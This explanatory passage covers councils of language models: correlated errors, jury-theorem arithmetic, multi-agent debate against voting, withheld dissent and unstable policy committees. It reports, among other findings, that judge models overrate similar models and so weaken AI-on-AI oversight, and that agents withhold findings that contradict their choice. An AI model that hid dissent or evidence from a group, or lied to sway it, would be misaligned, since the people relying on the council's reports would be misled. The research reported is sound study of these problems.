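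The idea that voting reduces errors goes back to the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question independently, and all have the same probability of being right, greater than one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

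If three members are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right in 89.6 per cent of cases. With five such members, it is right in 94.2 per cent.

Now suppose that with probability *c* all three members share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong, and that otherwise they are independent. A shared draw could happen because they learned from the same faulty text or are reading the same broken sensor. When it happens, the group is right 80 per cent of the time, like any one member. The majority's accuracy is therefore (1 − *c*) × 0.896 + *c* × 0.8 = 0.896 − 0.096*c*. If *c* is one half, the majority is right 84.8 per cent of the time, and half of the gain from voting is lost. If *c* is 1, the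 majority is right no more often than a single member.

Adding members cannot remove the errors they share. However many vote, accuracy stays below 1 − 0.2*c*, or 90 per cent when *c* is one half. Three members with few errors in common can therefore be more accurate than a hundred that tend to fail together.

### How far AI models share errors

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with N-version programming again because language models can produce extra versions of a program cheaply. Whether extra versions of a program, or extra models on an AI council, help depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

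Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with a third if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

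Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A council made up of each company's best model would therefore still tend to make the same errors.

Those percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *c*. The chance figures also assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. Models whose training has nothing in common might still choose the same wrong answer if it is cleverly written. The council would be just as wrong, but the remedy might be different, since buying models from more companies would not make the question less misleading.

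Another difficulty is that accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so their results will match in 82 per cent of cases by chance. A standard correction subtracts the chance figure from the observed one and divides by the largest excess possible. If two models with that accuracy matched in 91 per cent of cases, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by including the probabilities the models give each answer.

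Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore get scores that are too high.

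It is less clear whether models with common origins share more errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with the same pre-training lineage agreed on errors 42.0 per cent of the time, and models with different lineages 43.9 per cent. Both figures were more than ten points above chance. The comparison involved only 36 pairs of models, too few to overturn what Kim and colleagues found across hundreds of models, but it suggests that mixing brands does not guarantee independent errors.

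### When every model is wrong

Comparing models two at a time can also miss the cases that matter most, when all of them are wrong together. For example, take two groups of three members, where each member is wrong half the time. In the first group, either nobody is wrong on a question or exactly two members are, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. All three are never wrong together. In the second group, either exactly one member is wrong or all three are, again with four equally likely patterns, so all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions. Yet in both groups any two members are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent, so comparing pairs cannot distinguish the groups.

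Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often all the members of a group fail. Voting cannot correct such a failure because no member has given the right answer. Across 67 language models from 21 providers, every model was wrong on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. This was about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the similarity between pairs of language models. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

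The question format made a large difference to how often every model failed. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and made the models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10. If many models choose from a short list, one of them may well pick the right answer by luck. This affects how to interpret the results of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, which rest largely on multiple-choice questions. An AI council running a power grid would usually have to come up with the options itself, so there could be more cases in which no member thinks of the right one.

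A group's vote may be wrong even when some member is right. Chen tried every group of three from 15 models, and on a harder set of questions the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. The three-member calculation above never gives such a result, because it assumes equally good members. When the models were about equally accurate, however, Chen found that a mixed group beat repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

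*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. Five of its 17 voters belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped to outvote the best model when it was right.

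### What copies of one model do

Copies of a single model are the cheapest way to fill a council, and they can make similar choices as well as similar mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that were assigned to build a computer game together. They started at the same time, and 18 of them created a separate line of work in the shared code under the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

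Such sameness can cause trouble. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity, they all tried to get their own jobs through by sending requests about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This was a bad idea only because all the agents had it at the same time. People might have flooded the system too, but probably not all in the same way.

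Anthropic picked these examples and gave no measured rate or human group for comparison. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on its Claude models. Still, different starting information may not be enough to produce open disagreement. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that copies of one model expressed disagreement less often in discussions of political and social questions than models from different families did.

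### What agreement and disagreement tell an observer

An observer usually sees only the votes and has to judge how much to trust them. The example of the three members who are each right 80 per cent of the time shows how much that judgement should depend on shared errors. As before, *c* is the probability that they share a single draw.

| *c* | The majority is right | All three agree | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
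|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 76% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 20% |

As the members share more of their errors, they agree more often, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. If unanimous votes become more frequent, the council may be improving, or its members may only have become more alike. To tell which, an operator would have to test the members on questions with known answers, preferably open-ended ones, and count how often they all fail on the same question.

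When members are similar, their disagreement is more informative than their agreement, because if they contradict each other on a factual yes-or-no question, at least one must be wrong. A contradiction is a good reason to look for a broken sensor, but it doesn't show which side is wrong, or that the error is dangerous, as the Shuttle's false start demonstrated. If the members were given different values, disagreement doesn't indicate an error at all. The calculation also assumes that members vote separately and honestly. Discussion can spread one member's mistake to the others, and a lying member can create a split at will.

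The size of the majority can also mislead. Suppose that A and B on the grid council are copies that always give the same answer, that C is an unrelated model, and that each is right 80 per cent of the time. If A and B vote to cut the power and C votes to keep it on, the majority is right only half the time, because the second copy's vote adds no evidence to the first. With three independent members, a two-to-one majority would be right 80 per cent of the time. If C agrees with the two copies, the verdict is right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a unanimous vote by three copies. C's vote therefore helps show how reliable a verdict is, even though it can never change the result.

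## Language models that discuss before they decide

The members in the last section voted without hearing each other. If A and B make the same mistake about a sensor and only C notices it, C loses the vote. In a discussion, C can explain the mistake, but A and B could also talk C out of the correct answer. Researchers call this *multi-agent debate*, although the members usually look for the right answer together rather than argue assigned sides.

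### The standard procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later studies build on. Several copies of a language model answer a question separately. They then read each other's answers and reasoning and update their own, repeating this for a set number of rounds or until they all agree. If they still differ at the end, a majority vote usually decides.

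In one example, two copies of a language model were asked how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy added 175, 140 and 280 and correctly answered 595. The other confused what its variable stood for and answered 225. After reading the first copy's solution, it corrected the number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it changed its answer to 595.

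Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds got 81.8 per cent of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0 per cent for a majority vote and 67.0 per cent for a single copy. On school mathematics the figures were 85.0, 81.0 and 77.0 per cent, and the gap between debate and voting was within the margin of error. Sometimes every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. Du and colleagues noticed that the copies were quick to agree. Prompts that made them slower to agree led to longer debates and better final answers.

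### Debate against a plain vote

Later results cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from talking. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five copies of two small open models on seven sets of questions. It compared nine forms of debate, which differed in who could read whose answers and in the number of rounds.

| Average share of right answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
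|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72% | 62% |
| Vote without discussion | 77% | 72% |
| Best form of debate | 74% | 70% |

Debate did worst on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had seen their clearest gain. A vote among the five Qwen copies was right 99 per cent of the time. When the copies read each other's answers first, accuracy fell to 76 per cent after two rounds and 67 per cent after three. Debate beat voting in some cases, such as medical questions for which the copies played different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist. Accuracy there was 84 per cent with debate and 82 per cent with voting.

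The arithmetic results may conflict partly because voting left more errors for discussion to correct in one experiment than in the other. In the 2023 experiment, voting barely improved on a single copy, so the copies were probably making errors that a vote could not remove, and discussion had plenty left to correct. In the later experiment, voting had already removed nearly all the errors, so discussion could fix few answers but could make many correct ones wrong.

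### Why talking may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple account of how members change their answers. In this account, each member keeps a tally for every possible answer, and the larger an answer's share of the total, the more likely the member is to give it. After each round, the member adds one to an answer's tally for every member that gave that answer, including itself.

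Suppose three members each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. After one round, each member's tallies add up to 8, and its new chance of being right depends on how many of the three answered correctly.

| Right answers in the round | How often this happens | Each member's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |
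| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The new chances average exactly 60 per cent when weighted by how often each row occurs. Mathematicians call such a process, in which the expected next value always equals the present one, a *martingale*. A vote before the discussion would be right 64.8 per cent of the time (the sum of the first two rows), and a vote after it 64.2 per cent. The later vote is slightly less accurate because the members have all absorbed the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

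The proof assumes that a member's starting belief equals the average belief of those it hears, and that every answer adds one to the tally, however good its reasoning. The second assumption rules out persuasion by argument, so the theorem does not show whether argument works. If a right answer counted double for sound reasoning, the average in the example would rise from 60 to about 66 per cent in one round. Under the theorem, discussion raises expected accuracy only if something biases the members towards the truth. In the experiments, the members' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that these models had little such bias.

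Choi and colleagues then artificially tilted the discussion toward correct answers. When the software used an answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as a member gave it, accuracy rose far above that of a plain vote. Real councils have no answer key, so another version let members keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This improved debate, but with the Qwen copies it was still slightly less accurate than voting.

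Estornell and Liu (2024) prove in *Multi-LLM Debate* that as more copies of one model join a debate, a round becomes less likely to change which interpretation of the question seems most plausible to them. If many members share a misconception, the debate tends to settle on it, so discussion does not fix correlated errors. One of their remedies is to show members only the most dissimilar answers from the previous round, so that an answer doesn't gain influence just by being repeated. This and two other changes improved debate on four sets of questions.

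### Second thoughts, conformity and persuasion

A member that changes its answer during a discussion may have been persuaded by a good argument, followed the crowd, or had second thoughts. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, designed an experiment to distinguish these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions, in which it saw nothing from the others, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning.

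The copies changed 37 per cent of their answers when they only had to think again. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29 per cent to another copy's answer once they could see the others' answers without any reasons. Hao and colleagues count this as conformity. In a further 487 cases, a copy changed its answer only after it could read the reasoning, which is the closest these results come to persuasion.

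| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on seeing answers alone | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Switched only on seeing the reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reasoning did not lead the copies towards the truth more reliably than bare answers did. One explanation is that other members' answers are themselves evidence. A competent majority is usually right, so a copy can reasonably follow it. When at least one other copy had the right answer, copies were somewhat more likely to move to it than to abandon a right answer of their own. But about half of the copies that stayed wrong had no other copy with the right answer to learn from.

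Discussion did not make the group more accurate than thinking again alone. A vote on the first answers was right 76.2 per cent of the time, and a vote after each copy had thought again was right 77.35 per cent of the time. Full discussion also gave 77.35 per cent, although it used 57 per cent more text. Compared with thinking again alone, it corrected 107 of the group's answers and made 107 others wrong. Measuring accuracy only before and after discussion would have made the gain from thinking again look like an effect of discussion. Models differed greatly in how often thinking again changed their answers, at 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

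Qian measured what members said about each other's arguments separately from the answers they held. The 50 questions asked for opinions, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. Members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of their replies when told to seek common ground, but in 10 to 19 per cent when told to stress-test each other's positions. Yet in two-member discussions, they changed their chosen option in only about 4 to 5 per cent of turns, whatever the mix of models.

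To test whether the arguments had any effect, Qian ran the same point in a discussion twice for two of the models, once with the other member's argument and once with neutral filler of similar length. Each model then rated its own earlier statement from 1 to 7. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.7 after filler and 5.8 after an argument, while Inkling's differed by about 0.1. An argument could therefore weaken a member's support for its earlier wording without changing its conclusion.

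Qian also secretly instructed some members to oppose whatever they had just read. Their partners expressed disagreement in 76 per cent of replies, compared with 26 per cent in ordinary discussion, but changed their chosen option only slightly more often (7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent). Engineers who tell a council to argue may therefore get much more disagreement in the transcripts but almost the same decisions. Qian suggests giving the members different information instead.

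### When members keep their doubts to themselves

Discussion can correct a mistaken majority only if the majority hears from the members who are right. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why results on debate conflict, using four behaviours that earlier studies had repeatedly observed.

- A member that privately disagrees with the majority it can see withholds its dissent with probability *c* and states the majority's answer.
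- If it does so, it *internalises* that answer, or adopts it as its own private view, with probability *a*.
- A member that states its own view may reconsider. The chance is *ρ* multiplied by the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
- Reconsidering leads it to the right answer with probability *r*.

Now imagine a large group in which almost everyone is wrong. A member that is right withholds its view with probability *c* and then loses it with probability *a*, so the average loss from silence is *ca*. If it speaks up, it wins over *ρr* others on average. But it is also surrounded by dissent and may be talked out of its own answer, with probability *ρ*(1 − *r*). The net gain from speaking up is *ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*), or *ρ*(2*r* − 1), which Mansuri and colleagues call *γ*. Each round therefore multiplies the number of members who are right by

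1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The correct minority grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when *c* is below a critical rate:

*c*∗ = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

For example, let *a* be 0.5, *ρ* be 1 and *r* be 0.8. Then *γ* is 0.6 and the critical rate is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. If members withhold dissent 30 per cent of the time, the correct minority at first grows by 27 per cent per round, but if they withhold it 80 per cent of the time, the minority shrinks by 28 per cent. If *a* rises to 0.9, the critical rate falls to 0.4, because silent members then adopt the majority view more readily. If *a* is zero, silence alone can't trap the group, since members who publicly go along with the majority still privately hold the right answer.

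The formula applies when the group is choosing between two options, each member sees at least three others, and *r* is above one half, meaning that reconsidering helps more often than it hurts. A group above the critical rate can still end up right if enough of its members start out right, but it usually can't recover if nearly all of them start out wrong.

#### Estimating the rates from conversations

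The researchers asked every member for two answers in each round, because *c* and *a* cannot be read directly from a transcript. One answer was public, and the other came from a separate request that promised nobody in the group would see it. A member had an opportunity to dissent whenever its previous private answer differed from the visible majority. If it then publicly gave the majority's answer, the round counted as withholding. If its private answer in that round matched the majority's too, the round also counted as internalisation. The researchers calculated *γ* as the rate at which members facing dissent moved from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they moved from right to wrong. They used a statistical method that allowed for differences between tasks to estimate a range of plausible values for each rate.

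Their main task was a *hidden profile*, a puzzle in which the shared facts point to the wrong option and only the members' private facts reveal the right one. Five agents on a hiring panel had to pick the candidate with more positive findings. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical member also had one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it saw four against three and preferred the weaker. The panel's combined findings favoured the stronger. In each of three rounds, each member could reveal one finding.

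Across nine language models, the further the withholding rate was above the critical rate, the less discussion helped. Telling members that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. Telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. The pattern also appeared in two of three other sets of tasks. In the third it was unclear, and members changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right.

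Turning off reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write before answering, also increased the gain in all six models where this was tried, although in one of them reasoning could only be reduced. The change did not consistently affect how often members withheld dissent, but it made them less likely to internalise the majority's answer and more likely to correct themselves.

#### How much of this is silence?

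A weakness of the withholding count is that it includes rounds in which a member reads a convincing new fact, changes its mind and publicly joins the majority. In most of the rounds counted for reasoning models, both the visible evidence and the member's private answer supported the majority. Cases in which a member stayed silent but still privately disagreed with the majority appeared mainly in GPT-4o-mini and under the instruction to value cohesion.

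A follow-up experiment with four language models supports this reading. The researchers recorded their predictions before running it. When the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, discussion lost almost all its value, so open dissent matters. When the software published the models' private answers instead, only groups of GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models already gave the same answers in private as in public. Telling groups of those models to speak openly can't reveal doubts that their members would not express even in private.

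Even private answers may not reveal all dissent. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four language models after they had given in to unanimous colleagues. In three of them, it found traces of both the premise behind the model's original answer and the premise behind the colleagues' answer. The paper describes the original premise as "represented" and does not claim that the model still believes it. If the finding holds up, an operator might one day detect dissent that no member expresses, but the traces do not show which premise is true.

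### When each member holds part of the evidence

Anthropic ran its own hidden-profile test with groups of four agents, which chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts known to all four supported the wrong option, while individual agents held private facts that should have decided the matter. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

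A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the questions were not too hard for the models. The groups failed because members did not share their private facts, or because the others gave those facts too little weight. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, four coin tosses would produce a majority for the right option in 31 per cent of episodes. The weaker groups therefore did little better than chance, and some did worse. Their agreement was a false consensus because it reflected the few facts they all had and ignored their private ones.

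Mansuri and colleagues found that private facts stay private partly because reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents shared enough evidence more often, but were worse at drawing the right conclusion from it. Despite being the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion overall.

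This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that more capable models did better, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic compared different models on how often their groups were right, whereas Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within the same model and measured how much discussion improved on the first vote. A model can be better at using evidence and still be worse at sharing it. Some language models can solve hidden profiles, as Anthropic's strongest model did, although even its groups scored about 15 points below one well-informed agent. If the company can give every member the full file, it should do that rather than rely on discussion to assemble it.

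### When a lone dissenter is worth following

What the members can learn from each other helps explain why some results favour discussion and others count against it. Copies with the same information can exchange mostly answers and calculations, and a vote already captures much of the value of those. Discussion can still help if one copy makes a mistake that is easy to see once another points it out, as with the miscounted gems. It can help more when members hold different facts, but only if they share those facts and take them seriously.

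A lone dissenter with no special information is usually wrong. If five members each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a member who disagrees with the other four is right in only about 1.5 per cent of such cases. A rule that gave dissenters extra weight would then make far more decisions wrong than it corrected. There is more reason to listen to the dissenter if the other four are copies that make the same errors.

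Even a correct lone dissenter has trouble moving a majority. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues used an answer key to control how many of the four other members were right. Members ended up with the right answer in 5.6 per cent of cases when none of the others was right, 14.0 per cent when one was, 61.2 per cent when two were and 89.2 per cent when three were.

The kind of evidence also affects how often members withhold dissent and how much discussion helps. In HiddenBench, one of the extra task sets Mansuri and colleagues used, each private clue ruled out one option. Members withheld dissent least there, and discussion brought large gains. In a set of medical cases, where the decisive clue was weak beside a long shared description of the patient, members withheld dissent most and discussion helped little.

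Suppose C tells the grid council that the sensor is probably broken. A and B have already considered that possibility, so C's remark adds little beyond its vote. If C instead produces a genuine maintenance record showing that the sensor failed a test that morning, A and B have a reason to change their votes, however many members disagree with C. Anthropic warns that a council that trusts lone dissenters more readily is also easier to deceive, so trusting them more in general would replace one failure with another. A and B can avoid this by checking the record, because then they don't have to decide how far to trust C.

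The company can also record each member's vote before the discussion starts. If the majority later changes, an engineer can look for a fact or corrected calculation that explains the change. Without one, there is little reason to think the later vote is better than the first.

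## Policy committees of language models: false consensus and unstable verdicts

Whether homes or factories should lose power first in a winter shortage depends on how much weight people give to comfort, jobs and safety. No record can settle that question the way a maintenance record can settle whether a sensor is broken. The company might still put it to a council of language models, with one member assigned to prioritize safety, another cost and a third fairness. It would want them to disagree where those values conflict. If all three give the same answer only because they run on the same model, the company has a false consensus and doesn't learn what it would be giving up.

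Policy questions have no answer key, so researchers can't use one to see whether conformity does harm, as they can with factual questions. They can still check whether members argue from their assigned values and whether the council would decide the same way if asked again. Two experiments in 2026 made these checks, one each.

### Seven evaluators with assigned values

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) presents the AI Council, a system that works in three phases. First, three agents each argue for one policy option. They write position papers, criticise the other options and answer criticism of their own. Next, seven evaluators read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing each other's rankings. Finally, a larger model scores how well each evaluator's reasoning fits its assigned values.

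Each evaluator received an instruction that named a value and briefly defined it. The values were security, risk tolerance, pragmatism, performance and simplicity. Sela had planned a sixth, creativity, but a tie in the software's settings left no evaluator with creativity as its main value. Three of the seven evaluators had security as their value, so options that suited security had an advantage.

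One policy question was how child-welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options were an intensive programme with frequent home visits, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The other was whether a city should respond to unaffordable housing by controlling rents, loosening building rules or funding public housing with new taxes. For each question, Sela ran the council 25 times with one model in every role and 35 times with a different model for each evaluator, for a total of 120 deliberations. The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

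Sela measured convergence by *first-choice concentration*. If the most popular option is the first choice of *m* of the seven evaluators, then

concentration = (*m* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3).

The 7/3 is the number of votes each of three options would get in an even split. A unanimous vote scores 100 per cent, five votes out of seven score 57.1 per cent, and three votes, the fewest a leading option can have, score 14.3 per cent.

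Using different models cut average concentration from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent on child welfare and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent on housing. The formula implies that the leading option's average support fell from about 5.6 votes to 4.5 on child welfare and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. Both differences are too large to put down to chance.

It is less certain that variety itself caused them, because the only comparison was with one model, Mistral-7B, which may be unusually uniform. More disagreement also doesn't mean that members represent their values better. Of the three evaluators assigned to security, one consistently backed established methods, but another often argued about performance instead. Some of the added variety therefore came from a member that was not representing its assigned value.

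Not all agreement is false. The intensive programme offers more help per family, and it won all 25 child-welfare runs with one model and 32 of 35 with mixed models. When Sela rewrote the options to sound more equally attractive, the mixed-model verdicts stayed about as concentrated. Sela concludes that the debate was producing the agreement, but the programme may suit most of the assigned values.

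### Checking the reasoning behind a vote

The third phase is meant to distinguish real agreement from false agreement. For each evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, received only the name and definition of the evaluator's value and the evaluator's reasoning, without the vote or the other evaluators' answers. It returned a coherence score between 0 and 1, and the software multiplied the evaluator's ranking points by that score. A first choice is normally worth 2 points and a second choice 1, so a first choice from an evaluator with a score of 0.6 counted for 1.2.

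On child welfare, this weighting lowered concentration from 46.1 to 40.8 per cent, because some of the evaluators in the majority had reasoned poorly from their values. On housing, it raised concentration from 22.9 to 26.6 per cent. The two evaluators with the highest scores, those for performance and risk tolerance, both tended to favour looser building rules, so the weighting strengthened that group. A check on quality can therefore reduce the variety that a mixed council was meant to provide.

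Weighting can also decide the result. In 19 of the 35 housing runs, the weighted count had a different winner from the unweighted one. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gave broadly similar scores, so the scores are not peculiar to one judge. But both judges may give higher scores to reasoning that repeats a value's typical vocabulary, which is easier to do for some options than for others. Each small model also had only one role, so a low score could mean a weak model or a poor match between model and value. Sela recommends publishing both the weighted and unweighted counts.

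The scores also give a rough count of false consensus, in which two sides agree although at least one has reasoned poorly from its values. Among pairs of values that should conflict in principle, such as security and risk tolerance, Sela found false consensus in 21.0 per cent of pairs on child welfare and 7.6 per cent on housing. Both sides reasoned well in 55.2 per cent of pairs on child welfare and 44.8 per cent on housing, whether or not they agreed.

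### Why members with different values end up agreeing

Sela suggests two causes. Members may start out alike because they share a model and its training, or the debate may draw them away from their assigned values.

Three earlier versions of the third phase show how easily debate can do this to small models. When evaluators read summaries of everyone's criticisms, they moved to whichever option nobody had criticised, usually one that none of them had originally supported. They also gave up their positions when shown only the criticism from an evaluator with an opposing value. When they reread their own reasoning to check it against their values, no vote changed in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position entirely or give it up entirely, and never consider an objection and reject it. The evaluators in the final design therefore work alone.

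Other experiments also found that members converge during discussion. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on a small Llama model moved towards consensus without being told to, and longer debates ended in closer agreement. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) studied debates about who was to blame in a dispute. When the models reached consensus, the sets of values they cited had become 30 to 60 per cent more similar. If the company had assigned each member its values, the members would have been abandoning those values as they agreed.

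A member may also never take up its assigned position. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with different personas drafted and voted on a constitution. Two of the six model families failed to play the adversary even at the start, before there was any social pressure.

Groups of larger models also start out too much alike. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, using leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies. At the start and end of each run, the agents completed the same survey as the citizens, rating statements about the topic and ranking policies. They held a discussion between the two surveys in 1,320 runs, and the other 660 served as a baseline. At the start, the average distance between two members' answers was about 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for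 the citizens. Mixing model families raised the agents' distance to about 9.5, closing only about a quarter of the gap.

These agents had no assigned values, so copies of one model predictably gave similar answers. More significantly, models from different companies did too. The agents' answers moved slightly further apart as they talked, so discussion did not cause the similarity. The citizens' answers moved closer together during discussion.

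Flechtner then gave agents personas based on groups of real participants, which raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure. Flechtner measured the group's reasoning with the *Deliberative Reason Index*, which compares how similar two members' considerations are with how similar their policy preferences are. Two members can want opposite policies and still score well if their reasons differ to the same degree. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on average, while the agents with personas showed no reliable change. The test covered only 60 discussions, but it suggests that assigning values can create disagreement without improving how members reason about it.

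### How far apart do repeated runs drift?

Even if a council represents its values well, one run may not show what it would usually decide. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five agents discussed policy for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios covered subjects such as immigration, health and climate, and each had three options. In every round, each agent gave an argument and three numbers showing how strongly it preferred each option.

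Averaging the five members' numbers gives the committee's position in that round. If one run stands at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the distance between them is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28. Shimao and colleagues averaged this distance over every pair of runs. With *R* runs, where *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the position of run *i* in round *t*, the divergence is

*D*(*t*) = 2 / (*R*(*R* − 1)) × Σ ‖*p*ᵢ(*t*) − *p*ⱼ(*t*)‖,

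where the sum covers each pair of runs once. They then plotted the logarithm of *D*(*t*) against the round number and measured the slope from round 3 to round 20. A positive slope means that the runs move apart by a roughly constant percentage per round. With natural logarithms, a slope of 0.05 is about 5 per cent per round.

In one experiment, researchers removed all randomness by running the committee on a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which always chose the highest-scoring word. Exact reruns were identical. The researchers then ran each scenario with its original text, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes, checking by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same. The runs still diverged in nearly every scenario, and the committee's recommendation often changed.

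The individual models are already sensitive to wording, and discussion tends to magnify that sensitivity. When members of the same committees judged independently, rewording still affected the recommendation. The effect was often smaller than with discussion, though not in every scenario.

In a separate experiment, researchers sent identical requests about 20 times to commercial models over the internet. The committees' results still varied, even with the randomness setting at zero.

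| | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| Mixed models | 0.095 | 0.052 |

If those rates stayed constant from round 3 to round 20, the distance between runs would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in the single-model committee without roles, about 5 in the mixed committee without roles, and about 2.5 in both committees with roles. Roles therefore made the single-model committee less stable and the mixed committee more stable.

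The slope measures how quickly runs separate, not how far apart they are, so a committee whose runs differ widely from the start could have a low slope. The mixed committee also included models that the uniform one did not, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Still, the committee with one model and no roles was usually the most stable across the 12 scenarios.

### How a small difference spreads

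One of the assigned roles was a chair, which combined the others' arguments. In the health scenario, removing the chair's role lowered the slope more than removing any other role. The estimates pointed the same way in all five scenarios where the researchers tried this, though the evidence was strong in only two. Every member receives the chair's summary, which may be how a small change in it spreads.

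Shortening the committee's memory also helped. When agents saw only the last three arguments instead of the usual 15, the slope fell in all four scenarios tested. Shimao and colleagues think that agents magnify small differences by repeatedly responding to the same earlier arguments. But they did not measure the quality of the decisions, and a committee with a short memory might forget something important.

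In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced how a difference can begin with a single word. A language model gives a score to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). If the two highest scores are nearly equal, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and every later speaker then reads a different text. When the researchers directly disturbed the model's internal calculations at points where the scores were close, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials, compared with none of 2,560 where one token was well ahead.

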